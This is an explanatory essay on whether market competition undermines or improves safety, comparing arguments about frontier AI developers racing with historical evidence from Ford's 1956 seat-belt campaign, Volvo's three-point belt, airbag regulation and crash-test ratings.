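# Industries where competition and safety improved together, and what they imply for frontier AI

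## What it means for competition and safety to improve together

Firms that compete for customers may spend less on safety to save time and money, or more on it because customers want safe products. Economists have looked for both effects in industries such as cars, commercial aviation and nuclear power. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because a few companies, usually called frontier AI developers, compete to train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

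A common argument in AI policy is that competition makes frontier AI developers less careful than they would otherwise be. Sceptics answer that cars and airliners became far safer during decades when manufacturers and airlines competed hard. The strength of that answer depends on the exact claim it is meant to rebut and on what an industry's safety record can prove.

### The argument that competition erodes safety

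Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It contains a current statement of the argument that a firm investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. For example, a company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They add that governments may face the same trade-off if they see AI as strategically important and think other countries are taking fewer precautions. They word the argument conditionally throughout and list competition as one of several market failures, including harm to outsiders and unclear legal liability.

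Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain in more detail how competition can reduce safety. A company that is certain to be first with a new system will spend on safety as far as customers, courts and regulators make that worthwhile. If it has rivals, and coming first is worth more than coming second, time becomes more valuable, so the company moves some money from testing to development. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives its rivals a reason to make the same cut. Once they have all made it, their expected places are roughly what they were before, but their products are riskier.

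Suppose two developers can each test their next model for three more months or release it now. Each would most like to release now while the other tests. Its second choice is that both test, its third is that both release now, and its last is that it tests alone while its rival takes the customers. Releasing now is then better for each developer whatever the other does, so both release now, even though both would prefer that both test. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

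According to this argument, even companies that are neither greedy nor reckless will end up less safe than they themselves would prefer. In the extreme case, they cut safety so far that winning is worth almost nothing to the winner.

The argument assumes that being first is worth a lot and that a dollar spent on safety buys less speed than a dollar spent elsewhere. Race models, the mathematical versions of the argument, make the first assumption, but Askell and colleagues admit that it may be false for AI, since a company that enters later can use the leader's research and knows more about the market and the rules.

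Some experimental evidence supports the behaviour that the argument predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. But the unsafe option was attractive in this game because it was faster. The result is evidence of how people behave when the argument's assumptions hold, and it doesn't show whether they hold inside an AI company.

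Developers have described this pressure. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Charter, in which the company worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay "substantial" because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also told investors in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", a line quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal newsletter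 critical of the company. These statements show that developers believe caution puts them at a competitive disadvantage, but they are weak evidence of how large that disadvantage is, since a company gains both from blaming its rivals for haste and from advertising its own restraint.

### Why the argument may fail

Amodei accepts the argument but thinks competition can also push the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and that he aims to make safety something on which AI companies compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls the race to the bottom "very real" and contrasts it with a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, attracts people with it, and its rivals copy it. His main evidence is from hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned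 down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has a stake in the claim, and his evidence concerns employees more than paying customers, but the mechanism is plausible.

In theory, competition can raise safety spending at one level of a supply chain while the level above still spends too little. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several firms compete to sell products built on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider can still spend too little because it does not collect the full value of its safety work.

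A collective action problem among firms can be good for everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which firms would all like to avoid but which lowers prices for customers. Their opposite example is pollution, which harms the public. They also ask why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, given how much they gain from reaching the market early. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make firms in established industries bear more of the consequences of their failures. They do not test this explanation, and they acknowledge that the reason may be something else.

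*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a similar caveat that competition need not always reduce safety, and that anyone who claims it does in a particular setting has to show it for that setting. Older industries are useful for testing such claims because they have decades of accident figures. We need a few distinctions to interpret those figures.

### Rules, visible dangers and who pays

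A city that fixes taxi fares and limits the number of taxis is using economic regulation, which is government control of prices, routes, entry or profits in an industry. If the city also requires yearly brake inspections, that is safety regulation, which uses rules and inspections to set a minimum level of safety, whatever the state of competition. The city can abolish the limits on fares and taxi numbers but keep the inspections. Drivers then compete on price, and a taxi with worn brakes still fails its inspection. "Deregulation" here means only the removal of economic regulation, as with US airlines in 1978, when safety rules stayed in place. A good record after deregulation is therefore evidence about competition under safety rules, and doesn't show what would have happened without them.

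Observable safety is safety that a buyer can judge before buying, directly or through a test result. A shopper can shake a stepladder in the shop, but can't see whether the wiring inside a kettle will overheat and has to rely on someone who has taken one apart. If buyers can't tell a safe kettle from a dangerous one, they won't pay more for the safe one, even though it costs more to make. Askell and colleagues expect the same problem with complex AI systems, which they compare to aviation software that passengers can't check. Buyers can also learn from accidents after a product goes on sale, but this works only tolerably well for small, frequent failures and very badly for a failure that is irreversible the first time.

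Even a fully informed buyer may not care enough about third-party harm, which is harm to people who neither bought nor sold the product. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles for a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. The driver might have paid extra for better brakes, but a pedestrian in the road had no part in the purchase. Among AI harms, Bengio and colleagues point to sexual images generated of people without their consent. The product's price does not include the harm to these victims.

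The firm's share of the harm, *s*, is the fraction of the damage from a failure that the responsible firm pays through lost sales, liability, insurance or shutdown. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on a test that removes a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident. The expected damage is $5 million, so the test is well worth running for society. A firm that looks only at profit runs the test if *s* × $5 million is more than $1 million, or *s* is more than one fifth. If *s* is one tenth, skipping the test saves the firm $1 million and exposes it to an expected loss of only $500,000, so it skips the test.

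Even where courts work perfectly, a firm may pay only a small share of an accident's cost. A firm with assets of $50 million can pay at most a tenth of the cost of a $500 million accident, whatever a judge decides. Askell and colleagues note that companies may therefore give too little weight to the largest risks. Insurance helps only if insurers can cover the claims. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

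A failure can also cost the firm money through public backlash. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, is that developers will want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, because of how the public and regulators would react. This is a real incentive, but such a reaction affects careful and careless companies alike. Each firm therefore bears only part of the backlash from its own accident, and it may suffer from an accident it did nothing to cause.

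### What an industry's record can prove

People who cite cars or airlines against the argument may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that safety rose while competition was strong. Supporting it requires a trend in harm per unit of use, such as deaths per mile travelled, and some evidence that the firms were competing. Raw totals can mislead, because deaths may rise even as travel becomes safer if people travel much more. Even if the claim is true, competition may still have made firms less careful, because better materials, medicine or roads may reduce accidents while every firm spends less on safety than it would have without rivals.

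A stronger claim, that competition did not slow the improvement, also depends on the earlier trend. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents per billion trips, and the rate falls by 5 percent a year for ten years, to about 60. The government then opens the market, and the rate falls by 2 percent a year for another ten years, to about 49. Safety improved throughout, but the old trend would have brought the rate down to about 36, so the accident rate is over a third higher than it would have been. Competition may not be the cause, since the easiest improvements often come first and progress might have slowed anyway. It is just as possible to miss damage that competition did, because a new technology that arrives in the same years can hide it.

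The strongest claim is that competition caused the improvement. Supporting it requires a comparison group of similar firms that did not face the new competition over the same years. Suppose accidents per million trips fall from 10 to 6 on ferry routes open to rivals, and from 10 to 7 on protected routes. The open routes would probably have had three fewer accidents per million trips anyway, so competition accounts for at most one of the four. Even this assumes that both sets of routes would otherwise have changed at the same pace.

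Researchers can rarely establish this third claim. Competition tends to reach a whole country at once, which leaves no protected firms to compare. When it reaches only some places, governments or owners have usually chosen those places for reasons that may themselves affect safety. New safety rules also often take effect in the same years. And if competing firms develop a better brake and protected firms copy it, comparing the two groups will understate how much competition improved safety.

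Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day the company announced its training delay, as WPXI reported. On the same day, according to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes, which forces index funds to buy them. The price alone can't show how much of the rise, if any, came from investors rewarding caution.

All three claims are harder to support when the failure is a rare catastrophe, because a record without one is weak evidence about its probability. Suppose thirty ships sail for ten years without a sinking, which makes 300 safe ship-years. If the true risk were 1 in 100 per ship each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no sinkings, so the clean record barely rules that risk out. Researchers often count near misses or broken rules instead, because these are common enough to measure, but they then have to assume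 that whatever makes small failures rarer also makes disasters rarer.

### Four questions for every case

Industries differ in so many ways that comparing accident rates alone would explain little. Four questions identify the differences most relevant to the argument.

1. **Whom does a failure hurt?** A buyer who dislikes a risk can go to a rival, and an employee can sometimes leave or bargain. A bystander has only the courts and politics.
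2. **Who can see the danger beforehand?** It may be the buyer, an inspector or an insurer. Sometimes it is nobody, and that can include the firm: Askell and colleagues warn that a developer that is overconfident about its own system may spend too little on safety without meaning to.
3. **What does a failure cost the firm?** The timing counts here as well as the amount, since a lawsuit that ends ten years later may not trouble the managers who made the decision.
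4. **Which rules stayed in place?** Where inspectors could still ground an aircraft or close a plant, competing firms could cut only the spending above the legal minimum.

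## Ford and Volvo: selling safety before crash ratings

Before independent bodies scored new cars for safety, a carmaker that wanted to compete on safety had to convince buyers on its own that its cars were safer. Ford tried this with its 1956 models and gave up within months, while Volvo kept at it for decades. Ford's retreat gave rise to the saying "safety doesn't sell", which US carmakers used as proof that buyers did not care about safety features.

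### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, traces the campaign to crash research at Cornell University. Highway patrolmen and doctors in selected counties of Indiana, Maryland and North Carolina filled in detailed forms on real accidents. The results showed that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, contrary to a common belief that it was safer to be thrown clear of a crash. Ford then compared 81 cars with belts and 81 without, matched on make, weight, speed and type of accident, and found that belts reduced injuries by about 60 percent. The sample was small, but Ford acted on the result.

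Ford called its safety features "Lifeguard" design. Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly under the driver's weight, and a mirror less likely to shed glass. Seat belts and dashboard and sun-visor padding were optional. Belts and padding cost $25 and padding alone cost $16, so the belts added $9. The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*, a museum record of the sales brochure, gives the same price. Ronan also puts a front pair at about $30 with installation, so some buyers probably paid a good deal more than $9.

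Ford had a financial reason not to make seat belts standard. Each belt cost a manufacturer about $5, or $25 for a car with five belts. Ford expected to sell more than 1.5 million cars, so equipping all of them would have cost over $37.5 million. The company also did not know whether buyers wanted belts.

Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to about $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. It sent dealers brochures with crash pictures of Fords and Chevrolets, and a crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television. In one national survey a month after the launch, almost 60 percent of car owners understood what the safety package was for and associated it with Ford.

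General Motors (GM), which sold about half of all new cars in the United States, had resisted seat belts for some time. It refused to help fund the Cornell research, although Ford and Chrysler together paid for half of it. In 1955, a committee of the industry's trade association, chaired by GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, concluded that it would be "unethical" to recommend belts until more was known. The committee was impressed by experiments in which belted dogs suffered internal injuries when dropped in a cage. One engineer pointed out that the dogs were wearing window-washers' belts across their stomachs. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never published it.

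Carmakers cooperating in this committee had nearly agreed on a joint position against belts, but competition pushed GM to offer them. GM had said it would not, yet by late autumn 1955, with Ford's advertisements running, belts were an option on its cars. Ronan also found that GM and other rivals gave more space to safety in their own advertising. This is good evidence that one firm's safety campaign can change what its competitors sell, even if the change was small and brief.

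In late January 1956 Ford's managers told the public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling instead. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. The executives cited falling sales as the reason.

### Did safety fail to sell?

The market figures do not support the claim that the campaign drove buyers away. Ford's factory car sales fell 25.5 percent in 1956, but the industry's fell 26.6 percent. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little sign that the campaign reduced Ford's sales, but suggests that most buyers ignored it.

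Showing that the campaign helped is harder. Some Ford officials believed it sold about 200,000 extra cars in a bad year, but they had no comparison group. Chevrolet restyled its cars that year and Ford hardly changed its own, so Ford may have held its share because safety made up for dull styling. But Ford's share rose again to 30.4 percent in 1957, after its advertising returned to styling and power. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* says that selling safety did not increase car sales. That is a fair reading of the figures, but it is a much weaker claim than the industry's saying.

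Orders for the belts are better evidence of demand. Ronan's summary says that one in seven new-car buyers ordered them, but this figure, his best known, comes from a Ford press release about Ford's own customers. He also reports that buyers ordered belts in 11.2 percent of 1956 Fords, and estimates that 5 to 7 percent of new-car buyers across the industry bought them. These lower numbers are based on trade figures, which are probably more reliable than a press release headed "Public Will Buy Safety".

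Popular histories often give a much lower number. Origin Trace's *The History of Seatbelts*, for example, says that only 2 percent of Ford's buyers chose belts. No original source for this figure has been found, and it fits badly with Ford vice-president Robert McNamara's testimony to Congress in 1956. He said that demand had far exceeded expectations, and that Ford had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Ford's main division had about 1.47 million customers that model year. If 2 percent of them had bought two belts each, Ford would have needed about 59,000 buckles, only two months' supply at the rate McNamara described. Ronan's range of 11 to 14 percent for Ford is much better sourced. Since dealers ran out of stock, some people who wanted belts may not have got them.

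Seat belts, which 11 percent of Ford buyers ordered, sold well compared with some other new options. Only 4 percent of Ford's customers ordered power steering in its first year and 6 percent ordered tinted glass, though 25 percent ordered automatic transmission. Ford sold the new safety padding with 45 percent of its 1956 cars. But nearly nine in ten buyers went without belts, even though they were cheap, Ford had advertised them intensively, and its own tests had found them very effective.

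Part of the problem was that buyers could not tell a good seat belt from a bad one. Early in 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands and tested them using methods devised by a Cornell laboratory. Twenty-six failed, with broken buckles, torn stitching and anchors that pulled loose. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as options. There was no agreed standard for car belts, and GM's allies in the trade association had helped block an early attempt to write one.

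Why Ford stopped the campaign is still disputed. The safety advocate Ralph Nader wrote that a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to it, and that GM also appealed to its former executives at Ford. In this account, GM feared that talk of crashes would put people off driving altogether. Ronan treats the story as plausible but relies largely on Nader and later writers for it.

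Ronan also estimates that the ten-year delay in adopting belts caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths, which is almost certainly too high. He bases this figure on Ford's belief that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, which assumes that people would have worn them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them.

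### Volvo's three-point belt

Ford sold lap belts, which were a single strap across the hips. When a car stops suddenly, a lap belt holds the hips while the head and chest swing forward. Other designs had added a strap across the chest, and two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented a three-point belt in 1955. According to Volvo (2009), the earlier belts gave too little protection, especially at high speed.

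Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on aircraft ejector seats, designed Volvo's version of the seat belt. One strap crosses the pelvis and another runs diagonally over the chest, so that the strongest parts of the body take the load. The straps meet at a low anchor beside the seat and form a V that points to the floor, which keeps the belt in position when the body pulls against it. According to a 2005 Volvo Cars press release, the belt is one continuous piece that slips through the middle attachment, so the wearer can adjust both parts in one movement.

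Volvo delivered the first car with a three-point seat belt as standard on 13 August 1959, to a dealer in the Swedish town of Kristianstad. No US-style federal standard required this. Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, had lost a relative in a car crash and personally hired Nils Bohlin, who designed the belt, which suggests that Engellau's convictions mattered at least as much as any market research.

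Volvo then let anyone use the patented design for free, so rivals didn't have to design around the patent. Volvo gave up the chance to be the only carmaker with the best belt, and kept only its head start and the credit. Sharing the design made the belt more useful to the public, but it weakened the usual commercial reason for inventing it, which is to sell something competitors can't.

Other carmakers were slow to adopt the three-point belt even though Volvo let them use its patent for free, so the patent was not what held them back. By Volvo's own account, most customers and the rest of the industry took several more years to accept the belt. In the United States, carmakers mostly fitted separate lap and shoulder belts when federal rules first required shoulder belts in 1968, and only began to replace them with one-piece three-point belts in the mid-1970s.

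Volvo tried to speed up adoption with evidence. It ran crash tests before launching the belt in the United States in 1963, and in 1967 it presented a study of all 28,000 accidents involving a Volvo in Sweden over one year. In the study, belts reduced injuries by about 50 to 60 percent. People who chose to wear a belt may also have driven more carefully and had milder crashes, which would exaggerate the belt's benefit. But the result is close to Ford's from its matched cars, and US government figures quoted by Volvo Cars put the reduction in deaths for front-seat car occupants at 45 percent. The figure of more than a million lives saved, often cited with the story of the open patent, is Volvo's own estimate for seat belts worldwide, and most of those people were not in Volvos.

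### Safety as a brand

Volvo's research gave it a reputation for safety, which its advertising conveyed by showing how strong the cars were. The Autopian's *Crushing A Reputation* reproduces a 1971 advertisement with a stack of Volvos resting on the roof of the lowest one, and a later one with a truck parked on top of a car. The car's suspension has not moved under the truck's weight, so somebody must have propped the car up. Viewers could not tell how much extra support the cars in the advertisements had.

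Volvo went further in October 1990 with a television commercial in which a monster truck called Bear Foot drove over a row of cars in Austin, Texas, and crushed all of them except a Volvo estate. Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990) reports that the film crew used three Volvos with roofs reinforced first with wood and then with steel, and cut the roof pillars of the other cars. Time reported that the truck had initially crushed a Volvo along with the other cars, in front of 400 hired spectators.

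The Texas attorney general learned of the changes to the cars from a tip. Volvo withdrew the advertisement, paid the state $316,250 for its investigation, and apologised in 19 Texas newspapers and two national ones. It said it had learned of the changes only about a week earlier, and that the advertisement recreated a real event in Vermont in 1988 that a Volvo had survived. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Volvo, Agency Fined $150,000 Each for TV Ad* (1991), Volvo and its advertising agency each agreed in August 1991 to pay the Federal Trade Commission $150,000, without admitting guilt. The commission had never before made an agency pay for a deceptive advertisement.

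Volvo paid a total of $466,250, a small sum for a national advertiser, and the greater threat was to its reputation. The Autopian calls the results disastrous, but a reader commenting on the same article quotes a claim that sales of the advertised model rose by 19 percent that November and a further 38 percent the next month. The reader gives no source, and two months of sales would prove little. If buyers did forgive Volvo, it may be because they had other reasons to think its cars were safe.

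The case shows how an honest safety claim can lose its value. A television viewer in 1990 could not tell a strong roof from one with steel posts inside it, so a careful carmaker and a dishonest one could show the same picture. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, told the Los Angeles Times that Volvo was caught only because the trick was so flagrant. Even an honest version of the ad would have told buyers little, because being crushed by a monster truck is a very rare cause of death.

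How much safety added to Volvo's long-run sales is unknown, because the brand drew people who already cared about safety and nobody can observe how many cars it would have sold with a different image. Volvo's reputation did not keep it independent. Its Swedish parent sold the car business to Ford in 1999, and Ford sold it to the Chinese group Geely in 2010 for less than a third of what it had paid. Volvo Cars listed its shares in Stockholm in 2021, but Geely remained the majority owner. Volvo sold about 763,000 cars in 2024, then a company record but only around 1 percent of the world market.

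Small carmakers of every kind struggled to pay for new models, so these changes of owner don't show that safety was a poor strategy. The Volvo brand survived all of the changes. In 2012 its S60 saloon did well in a new crash test in which most of its luxury rivals did badly, and from 2020 the company limited its new cars to 180 kilometres an hour. For its EX60, a 2026 model, it developed a seat belt that uses sensors to adjust its grip to the wearer and the crash. Volvo's record suggests that a carmaker can survive for decades by selling to buyers who want safety, but it doesn't show that there were enough of these buyers to change the rest of the industry.

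### Belt laws and airbags

Ford's advertising had not made seat belts standard, and governments began to require them. Wisconsin did so for new cars from the 1962 model year. In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set safety standards for all new vehicles. The first standards took effect at the start of 1968 and required belts in every new car. Ronan argues that Ford's retreat hardened the industry's resistance on safety and may have helped bring about government regulation. McNamara had warned his colleagues at Ford that the government would soon step in if carmakers did not act voluntarily.

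The Henry Ford's *Buckling Up* notes that most Americans refused to wear seat belts even after they became standard equipment. Only 14 percent wore them in 1984, sixteen years after the federal requirement. New York's law requiring front-seat occupants to wear belts took effect in January 1985, with a $50 fine, and other states followed. By 2004, 80 percent of occupants wore belts. Public campaigns and changing habits contributed to the increase along with the laws, but two decades of voluntary use had achieved very little.

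Airbags offered a way around the problem because they protect people without requiring them to do anything. GM, which had opposed belts, was the first to sell airbags in quantity. It built a test fleet of 1,000 Chevrolets for 1973, then offered airbags as an option on some of its larger cars from 1974 to 1976. It had prepared to sell about 100,000 a year but stopped after selling roughly 10,000 in three years.

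GM took this as another sign that buyers would not pay for safety. Its critics said the company had hardly advertised the airbag option and had limited it to expensive models. Both may be right. Few buyers had seen an airbag work, and the option cost a few hundred dollars but offered no visible benefit until a serious crash. Ford's belts had cost far less and had been promoted in a national campaign, yet they went into only about one Ford in nine.

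The federal government meanwhile planned to require automatic restraints, either airbags or belts that fastened themselves. The Reagan administration revoked the rule in 1981. According to AAA Northeast's *Seat Belt History Timeline*, insurance companies sued and won in the Supreme Court. They were paying for injuries that carmakers could have prevented, so they had a financial reason, which carmakers lacked, to fight for the rule.

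A 1984 rule required carmakers to phase in automatic restraints, reaching all new cars in the 1990 model year. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed strong enough seat belt laws, but they did not. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, but the government encouraged airbags by letting cars with a driver's airbag keep ordinary belts on the passenger's side for several more years.

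Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would make driver airbags standard in all the cars it built in the United States. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had argued against airbags for years, but by 1990 he was promoting them in advertisements as a reason to buy Chrysler's cars. Rivals hurried to offer them too.

The rule had reduced the extra cost of choosing airbags. Suppose an airbag adds $400 to the cost of a car and an automatic belt adds $150. With no rule, a carmaker that fits airbags spends $400 more per car than a rival that fits neither. Once every carmaker must fit one or the other, the difference is only $250, which may be worth paying if buyers dislike belts that slide across them whenever they shut the door. Many did, so demand that had been too weak to sell airbags as an expensive option was strong enough to determine how carmakers complied with the rule.

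Law therefore explains why every new car had some form of automatic protection by 1990, and demand helps to explain why so many had airbags. The effects of law and demand can't be separated exactly, because much else had changed since GM's attempt. More people had heard of airbags, there was more evidence that they worked, and Mercedes-Benz had been selling them in the United States for several years. In 1991 Congress required front airbags on both sides in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Many carmakers had fitted them well before that deadline, so by then the law mostly affected those that had not.

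## Crash-test ratings and what carmakers did in response

In 1956 a car buyer had no way to check whether a Ford protected people better than a Chevrolet. That began to change in 1978, when the US government started crashing new cars and publishing the results. US insurers and a group of European governments and motoring clubs later set up their own programmes. All of them publish safety ratings, which are scores that a body outside the firm gives to products so that buyers can compare their safety.

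Crash-test ratings are meant to reduce deaths by leading buyers to prefer cars that score well, so that carmakers redesign their cars to score better. There is strong evidence that carmakers did redesign their cars, but weaker evidence on how much buyers cared and how many lives the ratings saved.

### How a crash becomes a rating

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal safety standards for vehicles, runs the US government's New Car Assessment Program. *Opportunities Exist to Enhance NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the method used at the time. In the frontal test, a cable towed the car into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour (mph), with the whole front of the car hitting the wall. This was equivalent to a head-on crash between two identical cars, each travelling at 35 mph. The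 legal standard then required a test at 30 mph, and NHTSA went 5 mph faster to make differences between cars easier to see. The extra speed raised the crash energy by 36 percent, because energy rises with the square of speed.

Two dummies the size of an average man sit belted in the front seats, and sensors record the forces on each one's head and chest. NHTSA converts these readings into a chance of serious injury, using data on how much force a human body can take. A car gets five stars if the chance of a serious head or chest injury is 10 percent or less, four stars up to 20 percent, three up to 35 percent, two up to 45 percent and one above that. Suppose the chance is 8 percent for a serious head injury and 5 percent for a serious chest injury. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 12.6 percent, so the car gets four stars.

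Frontal crash-test star ratings are comparable only between cars of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other, because the test is equivalent to each car hitting an identical car. Ratings from the government's side test can be compared across classes and weights because the same moving barrier hits every car.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by US car insurers, runs frontal tests in which only part of the car's front hits a barrier. In its moderate overlap test, 40 percent of the front hits a deformable barrier just over two feet tall at 40 mph. In its small overlap test, 25 percent of the front hits a rigid barrier five feet tall at the same speed, which is similar to a car's corner hitting a tree or pole. A full-width crash spreads the force across the front and mainly tests the belts and airbags. A crash at one corner can miss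 most of the structure designed to crumple, so it also tests whether the cabin keeps its shape.

IIHS measures how far the cabin has caved in, which the government's star ratings did not take into account. A dummy has only one size and one seating position, so a crushed cabin might badly hurt a taller person even if the dummy's readings are fine. IIHS grades the structure, the likely injuries to each part of the body, and how well the belts and airbags controlled the dummy's movement, then combines these into an overall grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A car can have a fault and still get a good overall grade. The 2012 Volvo S60 did, although IIHS's results page for the car, *Small overlap front*, records that the dummy's head slid off the front airbag into a gap beside the side airbag.

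The labels used in crash-test ratings affect what buyers learn from them. Consumer advocates told GAO that people associate stars with hotels, where three stars is quite acceptable. In the frontal crash test, three stars meant a 21 to 35 percent chance of serious injury. IIHS chose words such as "poor" because it thought the public would find them clearer.

### The three programmes

NHTSA ran its first rating tests in 1978, under a 1972 law that required the government to give buyers comparative safety information. At first it published the raw injury scores. It switched to stars for the 1994 model year, after Congress asked for something easier to understand, and later added ratings for side crashes and rollovers. It buys its test cars from ordinary dealers, so carmakers can't easily supply specially prepared ones. By 2004 its crash ratings covered about 85 percent of new vehicles sold,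 and the programme cost $7.7 million a year.

IIHS began its own ratings in 1995 with the moderate overlap test. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) explains that IIHS chose later tests by studying which crashes were still killing people. In 2003 it added a side test in which a barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the car at 31 mph. In 2009 it added a roof test, in which a roof earns a good grade if it withstands a force of at least four times the car's weight before being crushed by five inches. It added the small overlap test in 2012.

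Safer cars save insurers money, but an insurer that paid for crash tests alone would also reduce its rivals' claims, because their customers would end up in safer cars too. Insurers solve this collective action problem by funding IIHS jointly. Member companies have given IIHS and its affiliated data institute about $600 million in total. IIHS can also change its tests without going through a government procedure. It told carmakers about its SUV-shaped barrier before using it but did not involve them in the decision.

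The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first results in 1997. Several governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups sponsor it. According to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, the programme began testing despite major opposition from the car industry, and its early results exposed serious weaknesses in some everyday family cars. The Rover 100, for example, received one star out of four.

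Carmakers complained that the criteria were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting its occupants. In July 1997, five months after the first results, the Volvo S40 earned four stars. Volvo had designed the S40 before Euro NCAP existed, so its score showed only that the standard was achievable. Rover stopped making the 100 around the end of the year, but its basic design dated from 1980 and it had little future anyway. Euro NCAP later added a fifth star, and carmakers soon advertised their five-star results.

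### Did buyers respond?

The best-known evidence on sales comes from the first small overlap results, which IIHS released on 14 August 2012. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2012) reports that, of the 11 mid-size luxury and near-luxury cars tested, the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, the Infiniti G was acceptable, four cars were marginal, including the BMW 3 Series, and four were poor, including the Mercedes C-Class and Audi A4. The same day, Volvo Cars' press release *Volvo S60 Earns Top Rating of "Good" in IIHS' New Crash Test* (2012) named six models that the S60 had beaten. In 1990 Volvo had tried to prove a similar point by secretly reinforcing a car for a commercial, but now it could cite a test run by IIHS.

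*Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012), an IIHS study, covered 206 of the 314 Volvo dealers in the United States. About half said that more customers were asking about the S60. Among the 158 dealers who gave sales figures, S60 sales rose by 41 percent, from 267 cars in the week before the crash-test results were released to 376 in the week after. Sales of all Volvos rose by 18 percent.

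The 41 percent figure depends heavily on the starting week. Of the dealers surveyed, 156 gave figures for four weeks, which can also be used to compare the S60 with Volvo's other models.

| Week in 2012 | S60 sales | Sales of other Volvos |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July to 4 August | 317 | 729 |
| 5 to 11 August | 261 | 537 |
| 12 to 18 August (results released) | 329 | 493 |
| 19 to 25 August | 369 | 575 |

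The week before the release was a poor one for Volvo, so it may be a misleading baseline. Compared with the week before that, S60 sales in the week after the release were up only 16 percent, and sales of other Volvos were down 21 percent. That earlier week may be a misleading baseline too, because it included the end of a month, when dealers often push to meet sales targets. The S60's share of Volvo sales did rise over the three weeks, from 30 percent to 39 percent, but some of its buyers may simply have chosen it over another Volvo.

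*Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test Results on Vehicle Sales* (Cicchino, 2013) compared sales of a well-rated car with sales of a badly rated one. IIHS released results for 13 small SUVs on 16 May 2013, and the press singled out the Subaru Forester as a success and the Jeep Patriot as a failure. Researchers interviewed 275 dealers for each brand. Forester sales rose 14 percent from the week before the release to the week after, while Patriot sales fell 2 percent, from 426 to 419.

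Much of the Forester's gain may not have come from the rating. The later week included the start of a holiday weekend when many dealers hold sales, and Subaru's other models also sold about 9 percent more. But Jeep dealers had the same holiday and their total sales rose by only 1 percent, so the rating may have helped the whole Subaru brand. Jeep dealers were also much more likely to refuse an interview, and those who refused may have had worse experiences.

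The poor rating seems to have done the Patriot little harm. Only 38 percent of Jeep dealers had heard about it, while 93 percent of Subaru dealers knew about the Forester's success. Only 5 percent of Jeep dealers said a customer had mentioned Jeep's crash-test results as a reason for second thoughts. A bad score may therefore hurt a carmaker less than a good one helps it, at least in the first few weeks.

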